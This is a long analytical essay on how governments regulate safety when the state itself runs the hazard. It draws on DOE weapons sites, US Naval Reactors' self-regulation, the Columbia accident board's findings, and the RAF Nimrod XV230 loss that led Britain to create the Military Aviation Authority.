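# Independent safety regulation when the state itself operates the hazard

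## What changes when the government runs the hazard

Safety regulation is the part of government that sets rules for dangerous activities, checks whether operators follow them, and intervenes when they do not. Governments run many dangerous activities themselves, although most writing on safety regulation assumes that the operator is a company. The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns the country's nuclear weapons plants, navies run reactors at sea, air forces fly ageing aircraft, and government agencies have begun to build and operate AI systems. A department, agency or armed service responsible for such an activity is a state operator, even when a contractor does the daily work.

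Hazards run by the state can cause very large damage. In *Regulating Government*, a survey of American public bodies as polluters, Davies and Probst (2001) judged the contamination at DOE's former weapons sites worse in risk, scale and cost than any other hazardous waste problem. A federal working group had estimated in 1995 that cleaning up the federal sites in the Superfund programme would cost between $234 billion and $389 billion over 75 years, most of it at DOE sites. The usual remedy for a private polluter is a regulator who can punish it, but this gets complicated when the regulator and the polluter belong to the same state.

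### How a regulator controls a firm

The law first names a duty holder, the person or body legally responsible for controlling a risk. For a chemical works, this is normally the company that runs it. In many high-hazard industries, the duty holder must then write a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The case covers only that use and setting, so a case for running a reactor at one power level does not cover running it at a higher one.

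The regulator reads the argument and grants or refuses permission. In Britain, nobody may run a civil nuclear power station without a site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the statutory regulator, and the licence carries binding conditions. Inspectors then visit, ask for records and compare what they see with what the company promised. If they find a breach, the regulator can warn, order improvements, stop the work, seek a fine or a prosecution, or ultimately withdraw the licence.

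Any workable system of control needs a rule, a way to find out whether people follow it, and a way to correct those who do not. Scott, in *Regulating the Public Sector*, traces this scheme to the political scientist Christopher Hood, who took it from cybernetics, the science of control systems. When the state is the operator, the rule usually stays in place, and the problems arise in correcting violations and sometimes in detecting them.

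To see why, it helps to look at the sum a firm does. In the standard theory, which Konisky and Teodoro (2015), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, set out before amending it, a firm obeys when obedience costs less than the likely price of disobedience. Roughly, it complies if

c < pF + r

where c is the cost of complying, p the chance of a penalty, F the size of the penalty, and r the indirect loss, such as departing customers or a lower share price. Konisky and Teodoro argue that for a public agency c is higher, because its managers must win the money politically and cannot simply raise prices. They expect p to be lower and r to be lower too, since few agencies have competitors or shareholders. They hold F equal for both sides, so in their account agencies would break the rules more often even if every fine were the same size.

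### The same tools against a department

Even naming the duty holder can be awkward when a contractor operates the plant, a department owns it and a minister sets the budget. Once the law has named one, the next tool is permission, which works only if the regulator can refuse it. An American court once held that federal plants had to meet the emission limits in a state's clean-air plan but did not need a state permit, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Kentucky ex rel. Hancock v. Ruckelshaus*. Kentucky objected that it could then abate pollution but hardly prevent it, which seems fair, since a permit lets a regulator act before the plant starts up.

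Inspection changes less in principle than other parts of regulation do. But many state hazards are secret, and an inspector may need a clearance or an invitation from the department being inspected.

A company's owners bear the cost of a fine, but a government department pays with money that the legislature voted for some public purpose, and the fine often goes back into the same treasury. As Konisky and Teodoro point out, the regulator then punishes the public it serves. Legislators can also forbid the payment. In 1999 Senator Ted Stevens, angry about an environmental penalty against an Army base in his home state of Alaska, added a clause to the defence appropriations bill that barred the Department of Defense from paying such penalties unless Congress approved each one. Davies and Probst report strong objections to the clause, and President Clinton said it troubled him, but the appropriations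 had to pass.

Closure is the most severe threat a regulator can make against a firm, and the theory behind it assumes that a competitor will take over its customers. No competitor could take over from a navy, and Konisky and Teodoro remark that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could hardly threaten to put the US Navy out of business. A regulator might more plausibly stop one reactor or ground one type of aircraft, but the public would then lose what it provided, and the regulator would have to defend that loss.

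When the government runs the hazard, prosecuting the operator means that one part of the state prosecutes another. Under Britain's long-standing rule of Crown immunity, prosecutors cannot charge a government body under a statute unless the statute says so. A formal public reprimand, called a Crown censure, takes the place of a trial. In the United States, sovereign immunity prevents anyone from suing or fining the federal government unless Congress has clearly waived that immunity in a statute.

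A further obstacle in the United States is the theory of the "unitary executive", which the Department of Justice has held since the Reagan years. Under this theory, the president directs the whole executive branch, and its members have no disputes that belong in court. The Supreme Court accepted in 1949 that two federal bodies could have a genuine dispute for a judge to settle, but the department's theory prevails because the department acts as lawyer for nearly all federal agencies. As Davies and Probst described it in 2001, EPA cannot sue a polluting agency, and the agency cannot go to court to fight an EPA order. The limit on the polluting agency makes EPA's orders stronger on paper, but some of the officials they cite still thought EPA "toothless".

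Politicians have authority over both the regulator and the agency that operates the hazard. The White House can order an agency to comply or tell the regulator to back off, but Davies and Probst note that it issues such orders sparingly because each one uses up political capital. Agencies sometimes resist even direct orders. Money also matters, since a sum that is large for EPA is small for the Department of Defense. A minister can order a state operator to make a repair without going to court, an advantage that regulators of private industry lack. But the same minister may want a submarine that needs repair to stay at sea.

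### Wilson and Rachal's argument, and how well it holds

The political scientist James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal generalised from these difficulties in their 1977 essay *Can the Government Regulate Itself?* They thought one agency would seldom succeed in changing the behaviour of another when a public purpose required it. Koppell (1998), in *Differentiating Regulation of Public and Private Institutions*, groups their reasons into four categories.

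Regulators can lose financial leverage when the government runs the hazard. The government could withhold Medicare and Medicaid payments from a private hospital that broke the rules, but Congress funded veterans' hospitals through a separate appropriation that no other department could withhold. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, funded itself from its earnings and bonds. Public bodies can also defend themselves by citing competing goals. TVA existed to supply cheap electricity to poor people and had a worse environmental record than most private utilities. The Boston Housing Authority, which had a very poor record of complying with the housing code, argued that repairs would raise its tenants' rents.

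A regulator also has no control over another agency's staff, budget or structure. The federal office that policed fair hiring could cancel a private company's contract or go to court, but it could do neither against a government department. Finally, agencies are politically independent of one another and have political allies. Konisky and Teodoro retell how TVA lost a series of administrative and court battles over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam, then obtained an exemption from Congress. Wilson and Rachal concluded that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible", and that people who want more regulation might do well to leave daily operations in private hands.

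This argument is plausible, but all the examples concern public bodies. Koppell objected that without a comparison group the essay shows at most that governments struggle to regulate anybody. He also thought it overstated how well governments regulate private organizations. Cutting off a hospital's Medicare money would hurt patients, so officials rarely dare to do it. Regulators of private firms also have competing goals; the Federal Aviation Administration, for example, had to balance airline safety against promoting the airline industry. When Koppell coded a small set of published case studies, he found no dramatic difference between the regulation of public and private bodies, apart from a distinct culture and a different level of involvement by the courts. He called it a pilot study, and it is weak evidence because it covers so few cases and he coded them alone.

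Hood and Scott (2000), in *Regulating Government in a ‘Managerial’ Age*, called Wilson and Rachal's essay "valuable but sketchy" and objected that some regulators of government can prosecute while some regulators of business cannot. If so, part of what Wilson and Rachal describe results from particular statutes, which a legislature could change.

Konisky and Teodoro tested whether publicly owned facilities violate environmental law more often than private ones. They studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 larger water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. After controlling for factors such as size, past violations, and the wealth and demographics of the surrounding county, they found that public ownership predicted more violations. A public power plant or hospital was about one percentage point more likely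 to be a "high-priority violator", an increase of a fifth over the average rate. Relative to the average, public water utilities had 14% more health violations than similar private ones and 29% more failures to test and report. The gap in testing and reporting is probably better evidence about management, because health violations can result from bad source water, while a missed sample is a staff error.

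The evidence on punishment is more mixed. Public power plants and hospitals that broke the air rules were about 20% less likely than private ones to receive a financial penalty, but only 1% less likely to face a sanction of any kind. That 1% difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the 3% gap in formal action against water utilities. The compliance gap was also no longer statistically significant when the air analysis covered all large facilities instead of only power plants and hospitals. Konisky warned against simplistic conclusions in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

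The findings also call for caution because local governments owned 302 of the 346 public power plants and 3,605 of the 3,797 public water utilities. The typical case is therefore a state or federal regulator facing a town, which has far less power to resist than an air force. The compliance gap does appear when federal facilities are considered separately, but the enforcement results by level of government are mixed. Late water samples also reveal little about the chance of a reactor accident. The study gives good reason to doubt that public ownership guarantees good behaviour, but it mostly leaves open whether one arm of a national government can control another.

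### Regulation already inside government

Hood, Colin Scott and three colleagues spent two years studying the inspectors, auditors, complaint-handlers and standard-setters who oversaw British public bodies. They found a great many of these overseers, and published the results as *Regulation inside government* (1999). A follow-up article, *Regulation of government*, found that this oversight had grown markedly in the two decades to 1997. Governments therefore do regulate themselves constantly, though how well they do it is a separate question.

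They define regulation as one organisation trying to shape the behaviour of another, with an official mandate to do so and at arm's length, outside the line of command. A general who orders a unit to fix its aircraft is therefore managing it, while an inspector who holds the unit to a published standard, but cannot redeploy its staff or sack its commander, is regulating it.

Hood and Scott call the social and professional gap between regulator and regulated "relational distance". According to the sociologist Donald Black's theory, a regulator who is close to the regulated will be more informal and more forgiving. Davies and Probst saw signs of such closeness in their interviews, where federal officials referred to other agencies as "we" and "us". One school holds that former insiders make the best regulators, because they know the jargon and where to look. The Chinese imperial censorate took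 the opposite approach, recruiting only men with no close relatives in the bureaucracy they watched. The British study found close regulators, distant ones, and deliberate mixtures, such as an outsider at the top with insiders underneath.

Besides formal oversight, the book also considered control through competition, mutual checking among colleagues, and "contrived randomness", such as snap inspections. It concluded that governments were not using any of these methods fully. More oversight is not necessarily better. Hood and Scott cite Michael Power's complaint that British auditors had come to check an organisation's controls without looking directly at its work, though they add that Power offered no systematic evidence. A regulator who reads safety cases but seldom visits the plant could do the same.

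### Five tests of independence

"Arm's length" is still a loose phrase, and an organisation chart will not settle the matter. Five practical questions do better.

When the government runs the hazard, the regulator's independence depends on who can appoint and dismiss it, who funds it, and who can stop work. An inspector whose next posting depends on the officer under inspection has a reason to be lenient. A department that funds its own regulator can leave it short of staff without disputing any of its findings. A regulator that can order work to stop has more power than one that can only give advice the operator may decline, but that power is limited if a minister can lift the order the same afternoon.

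Getting full access to information is harder when the operator is the state rather than a firm, because of government secrecy. An insider with the right clearance may see more than a formally independent outsider. Where fines have little effect and court action is unavailable, embarrassing the operator in front of the legislature may be the strongest sanction left, so a regulator that needs the operator's consent to publish loses much of its leverage.

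### Five answers

Governments have tried or considered five main arrangements. Under self-regulation, the body that runs the hazard also sets and enforces its safety rules. By Hood and Scott's definition, this is management rather than regulation, and it fails most of the five tests outright. Its defenders reply that the operator has the expertise, and that nobody else can be blamed when something goes wrong.

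An internal regulator sits inside the operating department but outside the chain of command that runs the activity. Britain's Ministry of Defence set up the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) on this pattern after the loss of a Nimrod aircraft and its crew over Afghanistan. The ministry's Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator (DNSR) grants authorisations, which are its equivalent of licences. Both regulators belong to the Defence Safety Authority (DSA), which is also part of the ministry. Staff at internal regulators have access to secret information and know the work, but the department they regulate also pays them.

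An external regulator is a body outside the department with legal powers over it, like those the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation has over civil nuclear sites. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses civilian reactors, and reformers have repeatedly proposed giving it or another outside body authority over the Department of Energy's plants as well.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) is an independent advisory board that advises DOE on the safety of its defence nuclear sites. By design, it cannot give DOE orders, including orders to stop work, so its influence depends on what its staff can see and what they can publish.

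The remaining answer is to let courts hold the operator to account. The legislature removes some or all of the state's immunity, so that a prosecutor, a local government or an injured citizen can take the operator to court as they would a company. This mostly works after the harm has happened, and a country can combine it with any of the other four answers.

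## The case for letting an expert operator regulate itself

Self-regulation fails most of the tests of independence, but the US Navy has used it for its reactors since 1955 and reports that none has had an accident. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, a joint Navy and DOE organisation better known as Naval Reactors, designs the reactors for American submarines and aircraft carriers, trains their crews, and writes and enforces the safety rules. Hyman Rickover, a naval officer who later became an admiral, founded it in 1948 and led it for more than 33 years. His successors still quote him when they explain why self-regulation works.

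### Rickover's argument

Rickover held that only an individual can be responsible. "You may share it with others, but your portion is not diminished," he often said of responsibility, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026). If nobody can point to the responsible person after something goes wrong, he argued, nobody was ever really responsible. On this view, an outside regulator who approves designs can do harm, because the engineer and the regulator can each blame the other after an accident, which gives each a reason to check less carefully beforehand.

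The people who understand a naval reactor best tend to work for its operator. Headquarters engineers make all major technical decisions, which Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025) attributes to the complexity of the technology. Warship reactors have to withstand battle shock, stay quiet and change power quickly with sailors living close by, so experience with civil power stations only partly applies. An outside regulator would have to hire from the same small pool of experts or rely on what the operator told it.

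Outside approval would also take time. Rickover's group had a submarine at sea less than seven years after its office opened, and its engineers now answer technical questions from ships on operations. If a regulator had to approve each answer, a submarine might have to wait in port. DOE has used similar arguments against proposals to put its plants under the NRC.

Finally, the operator's own people bear the risk. A submarine's crew lives beside the reactor and depends on it for air, water, heat and propulsion. The current director, Admiral William Houston, told the Senate that he had led the sea trials of two new submarines himself in 2025 (*Statement of Admiral William Houston*, 2026). Shared risk is probably the weakest part of the case. The crew did not design the reactor, and people living around the ports that these ships visit bear some of the risk too. NASA has lost two shuttles even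 though astronauts bear the risk of its decisions.

### How Naval Reactors works

When Rickover retired in 1982, President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 to preserve the organisation Rickover had built. Under the order (Reagan Library, 1982), one director heads both a unit in the Department of Energy and a unit in the Navy. The director must have technical experience in naval nuclear propulsion. The secretaries of the two departments appoint the director for eight years with the president's approval, and both must agree to shorten or extend the term. A Navy secretary who wants to remove a director for holding up a submarine therefore needs the energy secretary's agreement.

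The director also reports to two departments, so if one ignores a warning, he can take it to the other. In the Navy, he reports directly to the Chief of Naval Operations, its most senior officer, and has direct access to the Navy secretary. He is also a deputy administrator of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of DOE that runs the weapons plants. There he reports to the energy secretary through the administration's head and can also approach the secretary directly, under the statute in GovInfo's *Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors*.

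Congress put the order's provisions into law in 1984 and again in 1999. The current version, which the legal database CounselStack reproduces, keeps the order in force until Congress changes it, so a president cannot cancel it alone.

The order makes the director responsible for prescribing and enforcing safety standards, and also for designing, buying and maintaining the plants that must meet them. This is self-regulation, except that the fleet's own officers run the reactors from day to day. Naval Reactors therefore looks rather like an internal regulator to a submarine captain, but to people who live near its laboratories it is both operator and regulator.

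Control begins with design, where headquarters engineers set the standards and specifications for all the work. Contractors submit peer-reviewed technical recommendations in writing, and the government also records its decisions in writing, so anyone can later find out who decided what and why.

Headquarters controls the crews just as closely. The director personally interviews hundreds of officer candidates. Those he accepts spend 24 weeks in the classroom and another 24 on a working reactor, either on a moored ship or on land, where they must qualify before going to sea. They must qualify again on board. Every officer must later pass an engineering examination administered by headquarters, and must complete a headquarters course before commanding a nuclear-powered ship. The executive order also gives the director a say in who operates, maintains or supervises the reactors, so he can keep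 weak officers away from them.

Headquarters also stations its own representatives at the laboratories, training reactors, shipyards and main contractors, where they watch the work and report to headquarters, not to the site manager. Congress's audit office, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), counted 919 audits of environmental, health and safety work by the programme's field offices between January 1988 and December 1990. GAO (1991) found that any departure from normal operation at the training reactors led to an incident report, which stayed open until the contractor had corrected the problem.

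### The record

At the end of 2024 the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program was operating 97 reactors and had accumulated more than 7,600 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). It reports no reactor accident in that time, and no release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment. *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief*, a later Navy notice in The Canadian Record, gives a total of more than 7,700 reactor-years from 273 reactors.

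A statistical rule of thumb gives an idea of how much this proves. After n reactor-years without an accident, the data are still consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true accident rate as high as about

3/n

With n = 7,600, the upper limit is roughly one accident in 2,500 reactor-years. For a fleet of 97 reactors, that would mean about one accident every 26 years. The true rate may well be far lower, but an accident-free record of this length is too short to show that. The calculation also assumes that the rate has stayed constant and that the public would have heard of any accident.

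The record covers only reactors. The Navy lost two nuclear-powered submarines, USS Thresher in 1963 and USS Scorpion in 1968, and Naval Reactors counts neither loss as a reactor accident.

### What the Columbia board took from the Navy

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, after foam from its fuel tank had struck the wing during launch. In its analysis of the organisational causes, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compared NASA with three bodies that handled dangerous technology well, including Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE, the safety scheme the Navy started two months after losing the submarine Thresher.

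SUBSAFE deals with flooding, not reactors. The Navy worked out how its submarine certification had to change, then limited each boat's depth and manoeuvres until it had passed the new certification. A programme manager who wants to relax a requirement needs approval from both the office that holds final technical authority and the separate organisation that verifies compliance. Sullivan told Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) that the Navy's deputy commander for ship design then held the technical authority.

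The third body was the Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research centre that checks Air Force rockets and certifies in writing that each is ready for launch. The board credited it with reducing engineering errors and cited a failure rate of 2.9%, against 14.6% for commercial launches. But the figures came from an Aerospace Corporation briefing, and the two groups of rockets may have differed in other ways.

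The board concluded that the engineers responsible for a technical requirement should be independent of the managers responsible for cost and schedule, and that only those engineers should be able to waive the requirement. It noted that at Naval Reactors, safety is the job of the engineers with technical authority, not of a separate safety office that only monitors them.

NASA's safety organisation was chronically short of staff and got most of its money from the Shuttle Program, so the program's budget affected how much safety support it could "buy". One official at the Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the Shuttle Program and NASA headquarters on safety, and so had to give an independent assessment of his own activities. NASA listed 4,222 hazards that could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and it had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. It had left more than a third of those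 waivers unreviewed for ten years.

During Columbia's last flight, engineers asked for pictures of the possible damage. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without images that might have shown it. The safety staff in the meetings said little. The accident investigation board wanted NASA to create a technical authority that would have the sole power to grant waivers and a duty to verify launch readiness. The authority would be funded directly from headquarters and have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

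Both sides of the argument about self-regulation can cite these findings. The board admired two arrangements inside the Navy and did not ask for an outside regulator with legal powers over NASA. But NASA was also an expert operator regulating itself, which suggests that expertise is not enough. The board's comparison is limited because it chose three successes and did not look for failed organisations with the same structure. The Navy model also separates safety from other duties less fully than the board recommended, since Executive Order 12344 makes the director of Naval Reactors responsible for procurement and fiscal management as well as safety.

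### What explains the record

In 1991 GAO reminded a House committee that it had testified "many times" about problems in DOE, and said it was a pleasure to discuss "a positive program in DOE", Naval Reactors (Naval Reactors Historical Association, *GAO Testimony on ESH at NR Facilities*). The rest of DOE also regulated its own nuclear safety, so self-regulation alone cannot explain why Naval Reactors did better.

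Long tenure may explain part of the difference, because a director who serves eight years will have to deal with the results of many of his own decisions. The Columbia board described the term as a minimum of eight years, but the order lets the two secretaries end it early, and Admiral John Richardson served only from 2012 to 2015.

Naval Reactors also has unusual resources. Its two main laboratories, Bettis and Knolls, together employ nearly 8,000 people and work only on naval propulsion. The programme has its own section in the National Nuclear Security Administration's *FY 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* (2025), which includes about $1.5 million for a fellowship to attract reactor engineers. Still, Houston told the Senate that many key buildings dated from the late 1940s and that the programme had about $7 billion in environmental liabilities.

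The programme's narrow task probably matters at least as much. Apart from an early experiment with liquid metal, every American nuclear warship has used the same basic type of reactor, which the programme describes as small and relatively uncomplicated. In an assessment titled *National Nuclear Security Administration*, the White House budget office gave Naval Reactors its highest rating and credited it with a "clear and unique purpose". An agency that must make bombs, clean up old sites and run dozens of different kinds of facilities has a harder job.

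Naval Reactors has had all of these advantages together, so we cannot tell from its record which matters most. British nuclear submarines, which have an internal regulator, offer a partial comparison. Naval Reactors has also had some outside scrutiny. EPA and state officials inspect its land sites under environmental law, and GAO found that it had often asked the NRC to review reactor designs and had acted on some of the comments.

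### Who would know of a failure

Most of the figures on the safety of naval reactors come from Naval Reactors. A large release in harbour would be hard to hide, since EPA and state and local governments do their own surveys for radioactivity. But outsiders might never hear about a near miss in mid-ocean unless someone in the crew or at headquarters disclosed it.

Outside scrutiny has tended to begin with allegations. In 1980 two former instructors made 17 allegations about a training reactor at Windsor, Connecticut, including leaking valves and asbestos dust, and GAO (1980) investigated. Nine years later, allegations about the Knolls laboratory led a House subcommittee chairman to ask for a much larger review. GAO noted that Naval Reactors had historically been exempt from most oversight.

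The auditors invited more than 4,000 workers at Knolls and its subcontractors to contact them outside working hours, checked radiation records back to 1967 and took 57 air samples of their own. They also reviewed more than 1,700 incident reports and found no accident that had damaged reactor fuel. They concluded that the allegations of unsafe conditions had no basis. Their review is the best independent evidence in the programme's favour, but it is 35 years old and covers laboratories and training reactors on land, not ships at sea.

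GAO also asked whether Naval Reactors used secrecy to avoid embarrassment. It found some wrongly classified documents but no sign that officials had singled out those describing problems. It still thought the amount of secret material had fed public mistrust. The programme says it has published environmental reports every year since the 1960s. Its general public report has been less regular, with no edition from 2021 to 2024, according to the Naval Reactors Historical Association's *2025 NNPP Annual Report (Gray Book)*.

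### Why the model has been hard to copy

NASA had good advice on safety oversight and years to act on it. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the Rogers Commission recommended a safety office with direct authority and full independence from the programmes it oversaw. NASA created an office that July but gave its head no direct authority, and the programmes and space centres still funded safety work. GAO called for central funding in 1990, but NASA had still not introduced it when Columbia was lost. Boehlert, the chairman of the House Science Committee, said in *Rep. Boehert Opening Statement at Hearing on NASA's Organizational and Management Challenges* that the Columbia board was following "a well-worn path".

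NASA had even begun to study the Navy, forming a joint team in August 2002. It published the team's findings on SUBSAFE in its *NNBE Interim Report* (2002) six weeks before the accident, and visits to Naval Reactors followed in 2003. Copying the Navy's approach was harder than learning about it, because shuttle managers would have to give up control over waivers and the safety staff's funding.

Expertise also takes a long time to build. Naval Reactors recruits many engineers straight from college and tries to keep them for life, while NASA had moved much of its technical work to a contractor in 1996 and lost experienced staff. Rickover had spent more than three decades building the organisation before Reagan's order protected it. Another government could quickly issue a similar order, but it would still need engineers with that expertise.

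The Navy model also depends heavily on one person, the director. Admiral Frank Bowman, who held the post in 2003, told Congress that clear, centralised authority was critical to the model's success, according to the Naval Reactors Historical Association's *2003 Bowman Testimony House Committee on Science*. SpaceRef's report on the same hearing, *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*, quotes a different aim for NASA, a process that would let people raise and settle safety problems without top managers having to intervene.

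## The Nimrod loss and a separate regulator inside the ministry

Britain's armed forces also used to regulate the safety of their own aircraft, but without the long tenures and legal protection that Naval Reactors has. That arrangement ended after a fire killed everyone aboard a Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod patrol aircraft in 2006. The defence secretary asked the aviation barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), led the Ministry of Defence to set up an internal regulator, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA).

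### How XV230 caught fire

Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* describes how the aircraft was lost on 2 September 2006 during a surveillance flight over Afghanistan. Eleven minutes after refuelling in mid-air, the crew received warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. Within a minute the fire had breached the pressure hull. The crew put on oxygen masks, turned towards Kandahar, sent a mayday and began to descend. They last spoke on the radio five minutes after the first warning, and shortly afterwards a Harrier pilot above them reported that the Nimrod had exploded. All 14 people aboard died. Haddon-Cave (2017) said British forces had not lost so many people in one incident in a war zone since the Falklands War.

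An RAF board of inquiry concluded that fuel had escaped during refuelling and caught fire on an exposed part of a hot-air duct. Haddon-Cave agreed that the duct had ignited the fuel. New evidence persuaded him that the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, though he thought a leaking coupling remained a realistic possibility.

The danger had built up over twenty years. According to the *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer Hawker Siddeley fitted the cross-feed duct, which carried hot air from the engines, in about 1969. British Aerospace added a cooling pack to the same ducting in about 1979 and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. The duct was hot enough to ignite fuel, and the refuelling equipment gave fuel a new way to reach it. In November 2004 a duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been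 a "wake up call".

### A safety case that missed the danger

By then the ministry was paying for a safety case meant to find hazards of this kind. The work ran from 2001 to 2005 and cost £400,000. BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, carried out the first two phases, and the ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave blamed all three and concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

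BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning nobody had yet shown they were under control, and 30% "Unclassified". It also made serious errors in assessing hazard H73, the risk of fire from the duct. Haddon-Cave found that, at a 2004 meeting, BAE Systems representatives gave the ministry the misleading impression that the company had finished the work.

The project team put a relatively junior person in charge of the task, accepted the reports without reading them carefully, and then classed H73 as tolerable. QinetiQ supported the sign-off without reading the reports. This is close to what Rickover feared, since each party could assume that another had done the checking. But nobody in the chain was a regulator with the power and staff to reject the case, so the episode does not show that a regulator would have made matters worse.

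Most of the people involved believed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. Haddon-Cave found similar problems in many of the ministry's other safety cases. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote some of them, and auditors tended to check how a team had produced a case instead of whether it was right.

### Cuts and reorganisation

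A review team had warned in 1998 that the Nimrod fleet faced growing demands with shrinking resources. *XV230 Chapter 13*, the part of Haddon-Cave's report that covers the cuts, describes how the ministry then set a 20% savings goal for its logistics organisation and reorganised it several times. The ministry grouped staff by project instead of by function, merged their organisations into larger ones and gave more of the work to industry. Haddon-Cave concluded that the fleet got less attention from experienced engineers during these years, even though its age meant it needed more.

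Looking after airworthiness became a part-time duty for some staff. A former senior officer told Haddon-Cave that by 2004 promotion required being "on top of your budget", whereas previously it had required being on top of airworthiness.

The cuts probably explain the project team's failures better than they explain the other failures. The design flaws were much older than the cuts, and BAE Systems did not work under the ministry's savings goal. Aerossurance, an aviation safety consultancy, also thought Haddon-Cave had not justified his criticism of "business" principles very well.

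Haddon-Cave's inquiry shows that an investigator can depend on a department and still criticise it harshly. Pennington pointed out in *Normalisation of Deviance* that the review had no statutory powers, sat in ministry premises and borrowed some ministry staff. Pennington thought its conclusions and its naming of individuals left no doubt about its independence. But Haddon-Cave was an outsider who did not need another job from the ministry.

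### Why the regulator stayed inside the ministry

Haddon-Cave called the ministry's airworthiness system unfit for purpose. Its rules were too complicated, several bodies shared the job of regulating, and people responsible for safety also had to deliver aircraft and save money. He wanted a single authority for all three services and for the ministry's equipment organisation.

The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* sets out what Haddon-Cave asked for and how the ministry replied. He wanted a full-time three-star officer (an air marshal or equivalent) to head the new authority and report to the second permanent secretary, a senior civil servant, instead of a service chief. The authority would have a ring-fenced budget, offices away from the people it regulated, and a status comparable to that of the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which regulates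 airlines. Its board would include members from the CAA and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

Several of these recommendations may explain why he did not give the job to the CAA. He wanted commanders to be able to fly an aircraft outside its approved limits when an operation required it. A civil regulator would struggle to judge whether a military mission was worth the extra risk. He also wanted senior airworthiness engineers to have worked with front-line aircraft, and few civil inspectors would have done so. These are good reasons to employ people with military experience, but they do not settle who should be in charge, because an outside regulator could employ such people too.

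### What the ministry refused

In December 2009 the defence secretary, Bob Ainsworth, accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations in *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), and Haddon-Cave welcomed the decision. Three of the four refusals made little difference to the new regulator. Those three were proposals to rename safety cases "risk cases", create a single professional body for safety experts, and change the title "Director General Change" to "Director General Stability".

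The ministry's remaining refusal concerned the "release to service", the document that allows a type of aircraft to enter service and sets limits on how crews may fly it. Haddon-Cave wanted the officials who issue it to join the new regulator. The ministry kept them inside the Army, Navy and RAF, though separate from the officers who manage daily flying, and agreed that the regulator would check each new release before a service issued it. The ministry argued that his plan would be less agile and would let commanders issue emergency clearances on their own authority, which it considered less safe than the existing system. But under its decision, the service that wanted to fly a new aircraft still gave the final approval. Blackburn, in *Ministers should always be ultimately accountable*, objected that responsibility appeared to stop with these officers rather than reach ministers.

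The ministry's acceptance was less complete than the count of 80 implies, because it agreed to some recommendations only "in principle" and then changed them. The regulator got an allocation from the ministry's ordinary planning process instead of a ring-fenced budget. Haddon-Cave also wanted the regulator to own the safety case for each aircraft, but the ministry gave that job to the commanders and told the regulator to audit them. This may have been better than his plan, since a regulator that owned the safety cases would have been checking its own work.

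### How the MAA works

The MAA began work on 1 April 2010 under Air Marshal Timo Anderson, according to DefenceTalk (2010). By 2014 it had 250 staff, 60% from the three services and 40% civilian, and Atherton (2014) described its head as accountable to the defence secretary. The audit panel had recorded in 2012 that he reported to the permanent secretary, the ministry's top civil servant. In both accounts, he did not report to a service chief.

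In 2006 it was hard to say who was responsible for the risk of a fire in a Nimrod. The MAA's system of duty holders makes named individuals responsible for such risks, much as Rickover thought necessary. Each service has duty holders at three levels. The head of the service is the senior duty holder, the commander of a large group of aircraft is an operating duty holder, and someone such as the commander of an air station is a delivery duty holder. Each is personally responsible for "risk to life" in the flying they control, and receives a letter that sets out this authority. If a risk is too great for a commander to accept, the commander should refer it to the next duty holder up.

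In July 2011 the MAA replaced the old rules with a single set that separates what people must do from advice on how to do it. Duty holders told the 2012 auditors that the new rules were shorter and easier to find, although the first wave had created a lot of work. In August 2011 the MAA introduced a certification process modelled on the one for civil aircraft. It applies to new military aircraft and to major upgrades, so a change like fitting the Nimrod's refuelling equipment would now need certification.

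MAA auditors visit the commands and agree action plans with them. Engineers in airworthiness posts can contact the regulator without going through their commanders. The MAA can issue directives that require immediate action on an aircraft, and in the year to March 2026 it used its strongest power to stop all crewed flying at one unit. It was concerned about how safely the unit was operating and how well the RAF was checking it, according to the Defence Safety Authority's *DSA Annual Assurance Report* (2026).

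### The move into the Defence Safety Authority

In 2015 the ministry merged its safety regulators into the Defence Safety Authority (DSA), which covers aircraft, ships, land equipment, explosives, fire and, through the DNSR, nuclear work. The ministry's accident investigators also joined the DSA. In *MAA External Audit Panel report 2014 (MEAP 14)*, Air Vice-Marshal Paul Atherton, the MAA's new director, said the merger would make oversight clearer and more coherent.

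It also lowered the rank of the MAA's head. Air Marshal Richard Garwood, who had run the MAA, became head of the whole DSA, and Atherton, an officer one rank lower, took over aviation. Haddon-Cave had asked for a full-time three-star officer for airworthiness, but the three-star officer now had to think about every other kind of hazard too. When an external panel visited two years later, everyone it consulted in the aviation community worried that the MAA would lose its focus on aircraft.

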